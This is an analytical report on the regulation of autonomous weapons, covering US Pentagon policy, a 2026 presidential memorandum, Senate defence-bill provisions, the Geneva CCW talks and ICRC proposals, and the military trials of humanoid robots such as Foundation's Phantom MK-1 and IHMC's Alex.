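The reviewers would have good reason to refuse. The robot would often lose its link indoors. Its design must also account for risks to people who are not targets, and it would be hard to show that it does without testing how well the robot distinguishes fighters from residents.

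Horowitz supports autonomous weapons, but his reasoning leads to the same conclusion. He thinks it is easier to show that software can recognise enemy ships and aircraft than individual people, and harder still to show that it can judge whether a person is a combatant. He expects even an autonomous tank to need a great deal of human oversight and a limited mission, because it could face so many different situations. As a rule of thumb, he finds autonomy more plausible on "cleaner" battlefields, and a house where a family may be hiding is nearly the opposite of one.

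Approval for the sentry would not cover the house robot, even if both were the same model, because the surroundings and mission would differ substantially. But the directive would allow the three officials to approve either robot if they were satisfied with the evidence.

### The targeting doctrine and the June memorandum

In April 2026 the US military approved a new targeting doctrine, the guidance that commanders and their staffs use to choose and attack targets. Bloomberg reported that the doctrine describes a future in which artificial intelligence starts actions while people monitor it. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop.

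If the "actions" include attacks, Bloomberg is describing a human on the loop, and the two statements conflict. Both could be true if the software only starts earlier steps, such as pointing a camera at a suspicious vehicle, and a person approves the attack. They could also be compatible if the Pentagon means Horowitz's operational level, where a commander approves the mission. The reply does not show which the Pentagon means, so it cannot be taken as a promise that a person will approve every shot. The directive requires the military's joint doctrine on autonomous weapons to comply with it, so the doctrine does not exempt weapons from senior review either.

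A larger change may come from the presidential memorandum of 5 June, in which the White House ordered the secretary of defense, whom it now calls the secretary of war, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for artificial intelligence that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Having a person on the loop could meet that definition, and so perhaps could correcting the software after a wrongful attack.

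Small Wars Journal (2026) suggested that the update might relax the thresholds for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. That could ease approval of a robot that uses a dazzling light on intruders, which now needs senior review if it selects them itself. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz assess a memorandum that makes the military chain of command accountable for the use of artificial intelligence and gives outside regulators no role. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

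The 90 days ended on 3 September. News coverage up to early December 2026 does not report that the Pentagon issued the update, so the 2023 text appears to be still in force, although officials may have finished a new version without announcing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same deadline, and for new testing methods at whatever level of secrecy officials thought appropriate. Some rules for testing future armed robots may therefore never become public.

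### The Senate's provisions

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy and spending limits for the armed forces. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

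The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its attack. The weapon would need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. It would also have to send its controllers enough data to monitor it, and record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

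These provisions would require a human on the loop but not in it, because a supervisor who can only stop an attack still satisfies a rule that operators must be able to intervene. They might be stricter than the directive for some weapons. The future missile Horowitz describes, for example, would be hard to reconcile with that rule because nobody can call it back.

Manual control of a humanoid can only be partial, so the rule could sensibly mean that a person can take over the weapon and choose where the robot goes while its software keeps it upright.

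The records could be the most useful part of the draft. A log with the camera images, the software's labels and the time of each human command could prevent a dispute like the one over the Kargu-2 drone in Libya. Recording the "logic" would be harder, because a neural network can label a man as an enemy without producing a reason a person could check.

The draft would also write the existing senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer weaken or abolish it by rewriting its own directive. The Pentagon's independent testing office, which faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, would have to make sure the weapons work as expected against realistic enemies.

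However, the committee does not want to slow the adoption of these weapons. It urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and artificial intelligence, and it would create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon already plans to establish such a command by October 2027, though support for it in the defence bill is uncertain.

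The bill's prospects were also uncertain in early December. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the bill's history up to mid-November. The Senate committee approved its version 18 to 9, but on 14 July a vote to open debate in the full Senate failed. The House passed a separate version on 22 July, 216 to 212. Staff from the two chambers' armed services committees then began negotiating a compromise.

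Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) lists the level of spending and the conflict with Iran among the main disputes. It does not list the rules on human judgment, which may mean that negotiators agree about them or that larger issues have taken precedence.

On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, began the procedure for passing a larger bill that might include the defence act. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that Thune said negotiations were continuing and the text might appear that weekend. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the bill expires and work starts again under Democratic leadership. The provisions might well return then, because Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

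### A flexible standard or a fixed rule

The main argument for a flexible standard comes from Horowitz, who says weapons differ so much that one rule about human approval would be too strict for some of them. A ship's crew cannot approve each shot at a dozen incoming missiles, and a homing missile already in service may give its crew no way to intervene after launch. The US military also expects that it could lose communications in a war in the western Pacific, and a weapon that had to wait for approval would then be useless. Horowitz argues that the directive requires developers to prove only that a weapon works and that soldiers can use it legally, which they should have to prove for any weapon.

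Supporters of a fixed rule can reply that nobody outside the Pentagon can check whether its judgment was "appropriate". The department writes the standard, applies it and can waive the senior reviews that enforce it, and the public does not learn the results. Human Rights Watch calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The June memorandum strengthens this criticism because it gave officials only 90 days to change a policy meant to restrain them.

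A fixed rule requiring operators to approve attacks would be easier to verify. An inspector can check whether a robot fires at a test target when its operator does nothing, but no similar test can show whether a commander exercised the appropriate level of judgment. Operators can approve attacks without looking at them, however, so the rule would still need the directive's provisions on training, controls and realistic tests.

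The arguments for flexibility are strongest when the target is a machine. Horowitz's detailed examples are about missiles, aircraft and tanks, and he expects much more difficulty with weapons that attack individual people. The directive already treats human targets differently, because its exemption for supervised weapons does not cover those that select people. Congress or the Pentagon could go further and require a person to approve any attack on a particular human being, while keeping the flexible standard for attacks on equipment.

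This would come close to the rule General Murray thought already existed. It would let a Phalanx keep shooting down missiles and a humanoid sentry shoot down drones, but the house robot would have to wait for its operator. Soldiers beside a robot that had lost its link would bear most of the risk.

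## "Meaningful human control": what other states and the Red Cross propose

Many states and campaign groups want a rule requiring "meaningful human control" over weapons. No treaty defines the phrase, but its supporters usually mean that the people who use a weapon must understand how it will behave, limit what it can attack, where and for how long, and be able to step in. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of conflict, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

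States argue about these proposals in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two more years drafting rules on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether those rules would be binding.

### Where the phrase came from

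The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. British ministers had promised that people would always control the country's weapons, and the group asked what that control would consist of. It wanted meaningful control over each attack, and it did not think a person who only pressed a button whenever a computer prompted him had such control.

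Meaningful human control is a different test from whether a person is in the loop or on the loop. An operator who approves attacks without reviewing them is in the loop but has no meaningful control. A ship's crew that is on the loop when a Phalanx gun fires at missiles may well have meaningful control, because the crew knows what the gun reacts to, decides when to switch it on and can switch it off.

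The United States prefers the term "human judgment". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it argued that an operator could control every part of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgment, approving its suggestions by reflex. It added that automation can sometimes carry out a commander's intentions better than manual control. Article 36 had made much the same complaint about pressing buttons by reflex, so the two sides share this concern despite using different terms.

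Human judgment and human control differ mainly in when a person's part in an attack may end. A commander can exercise judgment before launching a missile that nobody can recall, whereas control usually implies that somebody can still limit or stop the attack. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that in September 2026 the United States was still seeking flexibility on human judgment in a non-binding text.

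### The law that already applies

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) points out that whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it does, not how it looks. An armed humanoid therefore comes under the same law of war as a drone or a rifle. The main rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, and must treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to check the target and spare civilians. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

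Article 36 of the protocol, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to conduct a legal review to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Turkey never joined the protocol, but the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Turkey told the expert talks in September 2026 that each state should conduct reviews in line with its own obligations, according to a United Nations transcript made with speech-recognition software.

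A humanoid might get a new recognition network every few months after its review, whereas a rifle stays the same. The draft *Rolling text* of December 2025, from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), would have had states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. In September 2026 France listed the review of modified systems among the points still missing from the agreed text.

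### What a person must judge

The same draft states that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A robot, like a rifle, therefore cannot break the law of war. Engineers might still build a robot that helps its users obey the law, though this would work better for some rules than for others.

Software could help distinguish military objects with a clear signature, such as tanks or military radars, from civilian ones. It could also be programmed not to fire at anyone who looks like a child. But whether a man with a rifle in a stairwell is a lawful target can depend on his intentions as well as what the camera shows.

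Proportionality is even harder for software to judge. Suppose a robot finds two gunmen in a flat and picks up children's voices through the wall. Software could estimate how far a grenade's fragments would fly, but it could not work out the military value of killing the gunmen, because that depends on the commander's plan. They might be holding up a hundred soldiers, or they might be about to leave anyway. The law also provides no formula that engineers could program for weighing a military gain, such as control of a street corner, against a child's life.

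A commander could make this judgment beforehand and build in a wide margin, for example by forbidding the robot to fire if anyone unidentified is within ten metres. Supporters of autonomy think such a decision can satisfy the law. Critics answer that the judgment may be wrong a few hours later, and that the duty to call off an attack lasts until the attack is over. The December draft required a human assessment of legal obligations, with particular attention to how the weapon identifies, selects and attacks its targets, but did not specify when the assessment must be made.

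Russia argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that such weapons had big advantages for complying with the law, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made a better-developed case years earlier. He argued that a frightened soldier may shoot first to save his own life, while a robot has no life to save and can wait for certainty. This is a real advantage in a doorway, but if the robot can wait for certainty, it can usually wait for its operator too.

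### The Red Cross proposal

*ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021) describes these weapons as ones whose user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons designed or used to target humans directly. For all others, the ICRC (2026) wants limits on the types of target, on how long and over what area the weapon operates, and on the scale of its use.

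In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) asked states to restrict the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature". A tank or a missile launcher is military by nature. An apartment block becomes a military objective only because of how someone uses it, for instance when a sniper fires from the roof, and it may stop being one when the sniper leaves. The proposal would therefore let an autonomous weapon attack the tank but not the block.

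A soldier might object that the law already lets him kill enemy fighters, so a ban on targeting people would protect those fighters from an accurate machine but not from an artillery shell. The ban would also let an autonomous missile destroy a tank with three men inside. The ICRC's distinction between people and objects makes more sense as a rule about what machines can recognise. A tank is recognisable whatever its crew intends, but a machine would have to notice when a person stops being a lawful target, which can happen in a second if he drops his rifle.

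That argument would weaken if software became good at telling fighters from civilians. The ICRC would still object on ethical grounds to machines that kill people based on sensor data, whatever their error rate. States that don't share this objection would have less reason to accept the ban.

### The two-tier approach

Most treaty proposals take what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which bans autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully and regulates the others. The December draft followed this approach, prohibiting the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate and weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

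For the second tier, the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out by itself. The weapon was not to change its mission significantly, for example by learning during the battle, without a person's involvement. Users had to be able to deactivate it in time, or it had to have a mechanism to disable or destroy itself. Another clause would have restricted these weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

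The draft did not require a person to approve each attack. A supervisor with a stop button could meet its requirements, and in some circumstances a timer that shut the weapon down after an hour could too.

The first tier adds little to existing law, which already forbids weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Russia concludes that no new prohibitions are needed. The ICRC replies that specific rules give developers and users clarity, and that states have banned weapons before they caused widespread suffering. Its examples are the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration on exploding bullets and the protocol on blinding lasers. A specific ban also leaves less room for legal argument. A military lawyer can nearly always find circumstances in which a weapon would be lawful, but could not do so for a robot that selects people as targets if a treaty banned all such robots.

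### What China's definition leaves out

In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that almost no weapon qualifies. Under its definition, such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of the conditions or target, and learns by itself in ways that go beyond what people expect. Diplomats generally take the definition to require all five features.

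This definition excludes any weapon with a working stop button, including every weapon with a human on the loop. It also excludes a drone that nobody can recall if the drone attacks only tanks, or if its software does not change after it leaves the factory. A landmine is excluded because it does not learn. No sensible general would want a weapon that killed indiscriminately and could not be called off, so the ban would restrict China very little.

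A second Chinese paper, from 2022, sets stricter conditions than the definition suggests. In it, China accepts other autonomous weapons only if people always control them and can suspend them at any time, and if the weapons comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Read literally, these conditions require at least a human on the loop. They would rule out Horowitz's imagined missile, which nobody can call back. But China presented them as a negotiating position, and neither paper binds its army.

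At the September meeting, China's delegate said only that his government supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

### Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Ukraine

Russia calls human control important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. The United States also favours national guidelines over a binding treaty, Reuters reports. Their positions are similar, although the United States has published a detailed policy that outsiders can criticise.

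In its 2022 policy on military artificial intelligence, the United Kingdom promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. This standard is about as flexible as the American one. British diplomats praised the September text and asked for a new mandate with broad support, but they did not ask for a binding treaty.

LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the states that supported or could accept a protocol. Ukraine is on that list even though it has more reason than most to want freedom of action, since it is fighting a larger army and relies heavily on drones. The report does not distinguish the states that supported a protocol from those that could only accept one.

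### The talks of 2026

The experts adopted their final report in the early hours of 5 September. It affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, but by then vaguer terms had largely replaced the word "meaningful". Campaigners held a side event during the session about the retreat from that word, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

The definition, or "characterization", is the most useful part for classifying robots. Just before adoption, the chairman, Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that it covers systems based on what they can do, not the purpose their designers had in mind. By his understanding, a weapon that attacks a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, falls outside the definition, but only if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined that group themselves. It is not enough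 for them to set a category within which the machine picks its own targets.

This resembles the line the Pentagon's directive draws between a formation of tanks and a model of tank, and it has the same weakness when the formation scatters.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. It lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Earlier, in den Bosch had removed a paragraph on the making and transfer of unlawful weapons. In the transcript of 3 September, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations.

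The convention's Review Conference ran from 16 November to early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a set of rules, but decisions need consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block them. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia.

The parties instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Liu had warned in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026.

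A large majority of states want to go further and open negotiations. Seventy of the convention's parties, about 55%, had backed negotiations by September. In October 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). In December 2024, the full Assembly had voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a less far-reaching resolution, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against that one.

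Supporters could start negotiating a treaty in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or outside the UN, as states did with landmines. It could be stricter, but it would not bind states that refused to join. India, South Korea and South Africa warned in September against splitting the work between several forums.

### A robot for clearing rooms

An armed humanoid that enters houses ahead of soldiers has people as its targets, so the ICRC's proposed rule would forbid an army to let it select them. Adding a supervisor with a stop button would not satisfy the rule, because the robot would still select whom it attacks. A longer veto window would not satisfy it either, even though it would give the supervisor much more control in practice.

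The army could comply only if the operator approved each target instead of just supervising the robot. The operator would look at a particular man and choose him, and the robot could then fire only at him. As under the Pentagon's directive, choosing "anyone inside with a gun" would not be enough.

The table compares this robot with a humanoid sentry that guards a base.

| Humanoid | ICRC proposal | September 2026 text, as the chairman reads it | China's definition |
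|---|---|---|---|
| House robot that can attack only people an operator has chosen | Allowed | Not an autonomous weapon | Not an autonomous weapon |
| House robot that selects people while a supervisor can stop it | Banned | Autonomous, and lawful only if it can meet the existing rules | Not an autonomous weapon |
| House robot that selects people and that nobody can stop | Banned | Autonomous, and lawful only if it can meet the existing rules | Autonomous only if it also kills indiscriminately and learns by itself |
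| Sentry that selects armed drones while a supervisor can stop it | Allowed within limits | Autonomous, and lawful if it can meet the existing rules | Not an autonomous weapon |

A robot with two modes is harder to classify. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons "designed or used" to target humans, so a humanoid built with a mode for choosing people might be illegal even if its owners never switched that mode on. The chairman's capability test would also count the unused mode, but only to classify the robot as an autonomous weapon, not to ban it. Under either approach, locking the mode with a password or forbidding its use by standing order would not exempt the robot.

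The experts' text leaves each army to decide whether a robot it sends into houses can meet the existing rules. An honest review would probably find that it can't yet, because nobody has shown that software can tell fighters from residents in an unfamiliar flat. But a state that wanted the robot could privately decide otherwise, and other states couldn't check. Turkey recorded its understanding that the text allows autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". If an army took self-protection to include returning fire, its humanoid could shoot a man in a stairwell to prevent damage to itself.

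The ICRC's proposed limit to objectives that are military by nature would also affect robots without rifles. A humanoid that carries an explosive charge to a house door is attacking a civilian building that could be a military objective only because of how it is used, so a person would have to choose the door. The proposals do not cover a robot that only maps the rooms, because it is not a weapon.

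One objection to the ban is that an army that accepted it might face an enemy that hadn't, and the governments least willing to sign include two of the most heavily armed. This objection would be strong for weapons that shoot down missiles, where waiting for approval can mean losing a ship, but it is weaker for humanoids used in houses. If an enemy let its humanoids select people as targets, the defenders could still use autonomous weapons against those robots, because an armed robot is a military objective by nature and the ICRC's proposal would not protect it.

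## Humanoid robots that armies have bought or tested

News coverage up to 4 December 2026 does not show any army with humanoid robots in regular service. The US armed forces have paid for research and prizes, Ukraine has tested two American robots, and a state-owned Chinese arms maker has shown a prototype on television. Most public information about these machines comes from the people who build, sell or buy them.

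| | Phantom MK-1 in the United States | Phantom MK-1 in Ukraine | Alex | Norinco's humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | US Army, Navy and Air Force | Unclear, though the US government supported the tests | US Army | Norinco, a state-owned company, developed it |
| How much? | $24 million in research contracts | Unknown | A share of up to $490,000 in prizes | Unknown |
| What did it do? | Walked, moved blocks and held guns for journalists | Supply and scouting trials | Walked, tried to dig and collapsed | Crawled and placed a dummy charge |
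| Was it armed? | It held guns, but the military pilot excludes firing | Accounts conflict | No weapon reported | Dummy charge only |
| Who controlled it? | Software and a remote operator, in unclear proportions | Unclear | A person, by voice and then by remote control | Unclear in the main scene |
| Who says so? | Foundation and visiting journalists | Mostly Foundation | The US Army, the developer and a reporter | Norinco and Chinese state television |

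### The Phantom's American contracts

Foundation Future Industries, founded in San Francisco in 2024, builds the Phantom for factories and armies. The Phantom MK-1 is 175 cm (5 feet 9 inches) tall and weighs 80 kg (176 pounds). According to The Next Web, it walks at 1.7 metres per second, a brisk human pace, and carries 20 kg (44 pounds), which is less than many infantry soldiers carry. It costs about $150,000 to buy or $100,000 a year to lease.

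The Next Web reports that the robot operates partly on its own and partly by supervised teleoperation. Demonstrations for journalists leave unclear how much it does of each. One reporter drove an MK-1 through a virtual-reality headset and filmed it punching, walking and falling, according to EY's *Humanoid robots going to war?*, apparently a reposted article. The BBC saw an MK-1 walk, withstand pushes and move children's blocks. Humanoid.guide, which summarises the BBC's report, adds that the robot had no battery and no protection against dust or water. After a demonstration at Newsweek's offices, Miller (2025) reported in *Ultimate Warrior?* that there was "still a ways to go".

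TIME reported in March 2026, in an article that The Independent (Uganda) reprinted, that Foundation's research contracts with the US Army, Navy and Air Force total $24 million. Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* later presented the money as a single, recently won contract. Like TIME, The Next Web describes several contracts, and it reports that Foundation inherited some of them when it bought another company, Boardwalk. One of these was an Air Force award of about $1.8 million that had originally gone to Boardwalk.

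The $24 million is for research, not a production order, though it would buy 160 Phantoms at the list price. One of the contracts is in the third phase of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, in which a government agency can take up a small company's earlier research. According to TIME, this effectively makes Foundation an approved military vendor. The approval doesn't cover the robot itself, so an armed Phantom would still have to pass the Pentagon's tests and reviews for weapons.

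The most specific military plan is the training with explosives on doors, part of the Marine Corps' "methods of entry" course. That training had not yet begun in March 2026. LeBlanc told CBN in October that the most excitement so far had been about maintaining aircraft, especially drones. This work would require dexterous hands but no weapon. He imagines two humanoids servicing a drone at one base in the Pacific, then climbing aboard and flying with it to the next.

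LeBlanc also told TIME that the company was in "very close contact" with the Department of Homeland Security about patrolling the southern US border. Most of the people a robot met there would be civilians, and the Pentagon's directive would not apply because Homeland Security is a separate department.

### The trials in Ukraine

Foundation sent two MK-1s to Ukraine in February 2026 and called this the first known use of humanoids in a combat theatre. According to eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions*, the tests involved Ukrainian officials, had US government support and focused on fetching and carrying supplies in dangerous areas. The Independent (Uganda) reports that the robots were initially meant to support reconnaissance at the front, and The Next Web mentions both tasks.

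The Next Web doesn't report how many runs the robots made, how far they walked or how often an operator had to take over. Without those figures, it is unclear whether a robot that completed a supply run navigated on its own or a soldier steered it throughout.

Foundation is also the source of most of these accounts. Even *Humanoid Robot Soldiers Have Arrived in Ukraine*, from the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, relies on what the company told TIME about the delivery.

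It is also unclear how the robots were powered. Humanoid.guide describes the MK-1 as having no battery, and if that was true of these robots, they could walk only as far as a power cable reached. But The Next Web reports that the next model, the MK-2, will have larger battery packs, which suggests that at least some MK-1s had batteries. The robots in Ukraine may have differed from the one the BBC saw.

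### Handling weapons or firing them

According to Humanoid.guide, Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told the BBC that the US military pilot covers handling weapons but not firing them, while the testing in Ukraine includes weaponisation. This could mean that Ukrainian soldiers were already trying out a Phantom that could shoot.

Other accounts make that unlikely. Pathak told Euronews in 2026 that he expected to begin testing weapons options "as early as next year", building on the Ukrainian pilots, according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* reports that the robots in the Ukrainian tests can inspect and transport weapons. The statements are consistent if "weaponisation" in Ukraine meant preparing the robot for weapons or having it pick them up and carry them, with firing tests to follow in 2027,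 but not if it meant live fire. No report describes a Phantom firing a weapon there.

Directive 3000.09 binds American forces but not Ukrainian ones, so it matters where the firing tests take place. If Ukraine's army wanted a Phantom that selected its own targets, the Pentagon's senior reviews would not apply. The law of war, Ukraine's own rules and any limits Foundation had built into the robot would still apply.

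### What Foundation promises

NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers* notes that major robotics companies have pledged not to weaponise their products. Foundation promises only that a person will decide on lethal force, and reports describe that promise differently. TIME reports that the company intends a human to approve an attack before the robot carries it out, which would put a person in the loop. The Next Web writes that operators keep final authority over lethal decisions, which could also describe a supervisor with a veto.

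Both articles also repeat the mistaken belief that Pentagon policy already requires human approval, which makes a voluntary promise look like a legal duty.

Competition could make the promise harder to keep. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, told TIME that taking humans out of the loop is extremely appealing and called it "a slippery slope". LeBlanc argues that it makes little sense for the United States to hold off on humanoids while its adversaries invest in them. He was defending investment in the technology, not attacks without human approval, but the same argument could be used against requiring approval if an enemy's robots began firing without it.

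### Fedorov's six-month challenge

Ukrainian interest in humanoids extends beyond the two Phantoms. In July, Amir wrote in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots* (2026) that Ukraine "might have just greenlit" combat humanoids, but that conditions at the front favoured much simpler machines. In September, Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, set his challenge to achieve a confirmed battlefield result with a humanoid within six months, by March 2027.

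A humanoid might achieve a battlefield result without shooting, for example by carrying ammunition to a trench under fire or finding a Russian position in a cellar. A robot could therefore meet the challenge without showing that it can fight, and an operator could control it remotely throughout. The requirement for confirmation is harder to meet, since nobody outside Foundation has yet published detailed results from the Phantom's trials. A useful confirmation would include the operator's control record as well as video of the robot.

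### Production targets and output

Foundation's production targets far exceed its known output. In an interview with Koetsier in *Terminator?*, Pathak discussed shipping 10,000 robots the following year and 40,000 the year after. The Next Web reports targets of 10,000 in 2026 and 50,000 by the end of 2027, while Humanoid.guide gives a rate of at least 40,000 a year by the end of 2027.

These figures are consistent if 50,000 is the total for both years. Pathak's revenue forecasts support this reading. He expected about $1 billion a year from the first 10,000 robots and $5 billion after the next 40,000. At the lease price of $100,000, those amounts correspond to totals of 10,000 and 50,000 robots.

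Foundation's starting point was 40 robots in 2025, according to The Next Web, so reaching 10,000 in 2026 would mean multiplying output by 250 in one year. The company had raised roughly $21 million by then and was seeking another $500 million, whereas 10,000 Phantoms would cost $1.5 billion at list price. Hyundai, which owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, has far more manufacturing experience but has set a later date for a similar goal. It is aiming for the capacity to build 30,000 Atlas humanoids a year, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026).

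bzh.life reports that Foundation thinks the price of a Phantom could fall below $20,000 if the company made 500,000 of them. At its planned long-term rate of 30,000 a year, making that many would take almost 17 years.

The company also wants Phantoms on US front lines within 18 months, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*. An unarmed robot that carried supplies could meet this deadline much more easily than an armed one, since Pathak does not expect to start testing weapons options until 2027. Even the unarmed version would need to improve quickly, because today's commercial humanoids can barely handle warehouse packing, as Dean Fankhauser of Robozaps told the BBC.

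Foundation's record is another reason to treat its targets cautiously. In June 2024 CNBC reported that the company had raised money with exaggerated claims about General Motors, including a supposed commitment to invest and a $300 million order. General Motors denied all of these claims. LeBlanc confirmed the denial and said he was "embarrassed" that the marketing material existed.

### Eric Trump and the Pentagon contracts

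Eric Trump, one of the president's sons, has invested in Foundation and is its chief strategy adviser. He appeared on Fox Business with Pathak to promote the $24 million in contracts, and said he had invested because of the pressure to surpass China. "We have to win this race," he said. Pathak argued that the United States was competitive in the air but needed to be better prepared on land.

Senator Elizabeth Warren responded by calling the contracts "corruption in plain sight" and asking whether the Pentagon was a cash machine for the president's children. The Next Web's report of her remarks includes no reply from Foundation. Trump's and Pathak's argument about China is a reason for the Pentagon to study humanoids, but not for paying this company in particular to do it.

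The available dates don't show whether Trump's position helped the company. TIME described him as newly appointed in the same article that reported the $24 million, so the company probably won at least some of the contracts before he became its adviser. But he was also an investor, and neither TIME nor The Next Web says when he invested or when the company won each contract. The money that came with Boardwalk weakens the charge a little, because the Air Force had first awarded it to another company.

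There is a conflict of interest even if Trump influenced no award. He commands the officials who would review an autonomous Phantom, and he appoints the deputy secretary of defense, who can waive their review in an urgent case. Trump's son stands to gain if the officials approve the robot.

### The US Army's competition

The US Army's search for humanoids has produced better evidence because it includes the failures. xTechHumanoid is the humanoid competition that the news covered in October. It is also the event described in reports of the Army backing a robot with ballistic protection, such as TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026). The Army ran the competition with the Humanoid Community of Collaboration, a group from across the US armed forces formed in December 2023.

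The competition opened with the aim of producing prototype humanoids that could work alongside soldiers, according to Hepburn (2025) in *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*. The Army offered up to $490,000 in prizes, about the price of three Phantoms. This included $25,000 for each of ten finalists, $75,000 each for up to two complete robots, and $30,000 each for up to three subsystems. Winners could also receive follow-on contracts from a pool of up to $1.25 million. Centrum.cz's *Armáda USA vybrala humanoida Alex pro místa, kde vojákům hrozí smrt* (2026) says that this money would pay for a prototype for further tests, and that the Army has not announced a larger purchase.

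The Army received 103 proposals. Nine finalists demonstrated their technology at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September, and the Army named five winners the next day, according to Kent's *How Robotics Competition Champions are Shaping the Future of Military Tech*. Only one winner, Alex, was a complete humanoid. The other four were two power systems, a set of fingertip sensors and a piece of software.

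Alex comes from IHMC, a non-profit research institute in Florida. It is 179 cm tall, weighs 85 kg and has 29 joints. Its makers say it can carry more than 15 kg, walk faster than 1.5 metres per second and operate for more than two hours on a battery, though Centrum.cz points out that they don't say what it would be doing during that time. Kent lists ballistic protection among Alex's features but doesn't specify which bullets or fragments it would stop.

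Terrill describes a video of the competition. Alex obeys spoken commands to walk across a field, and then a person with a remote control guides it through woods and over gravel. It picks up a small shovel, begins to dig and tries to tip the earth into a bucket, but misses. Finally it collapses, and people carry it away on a gurney.

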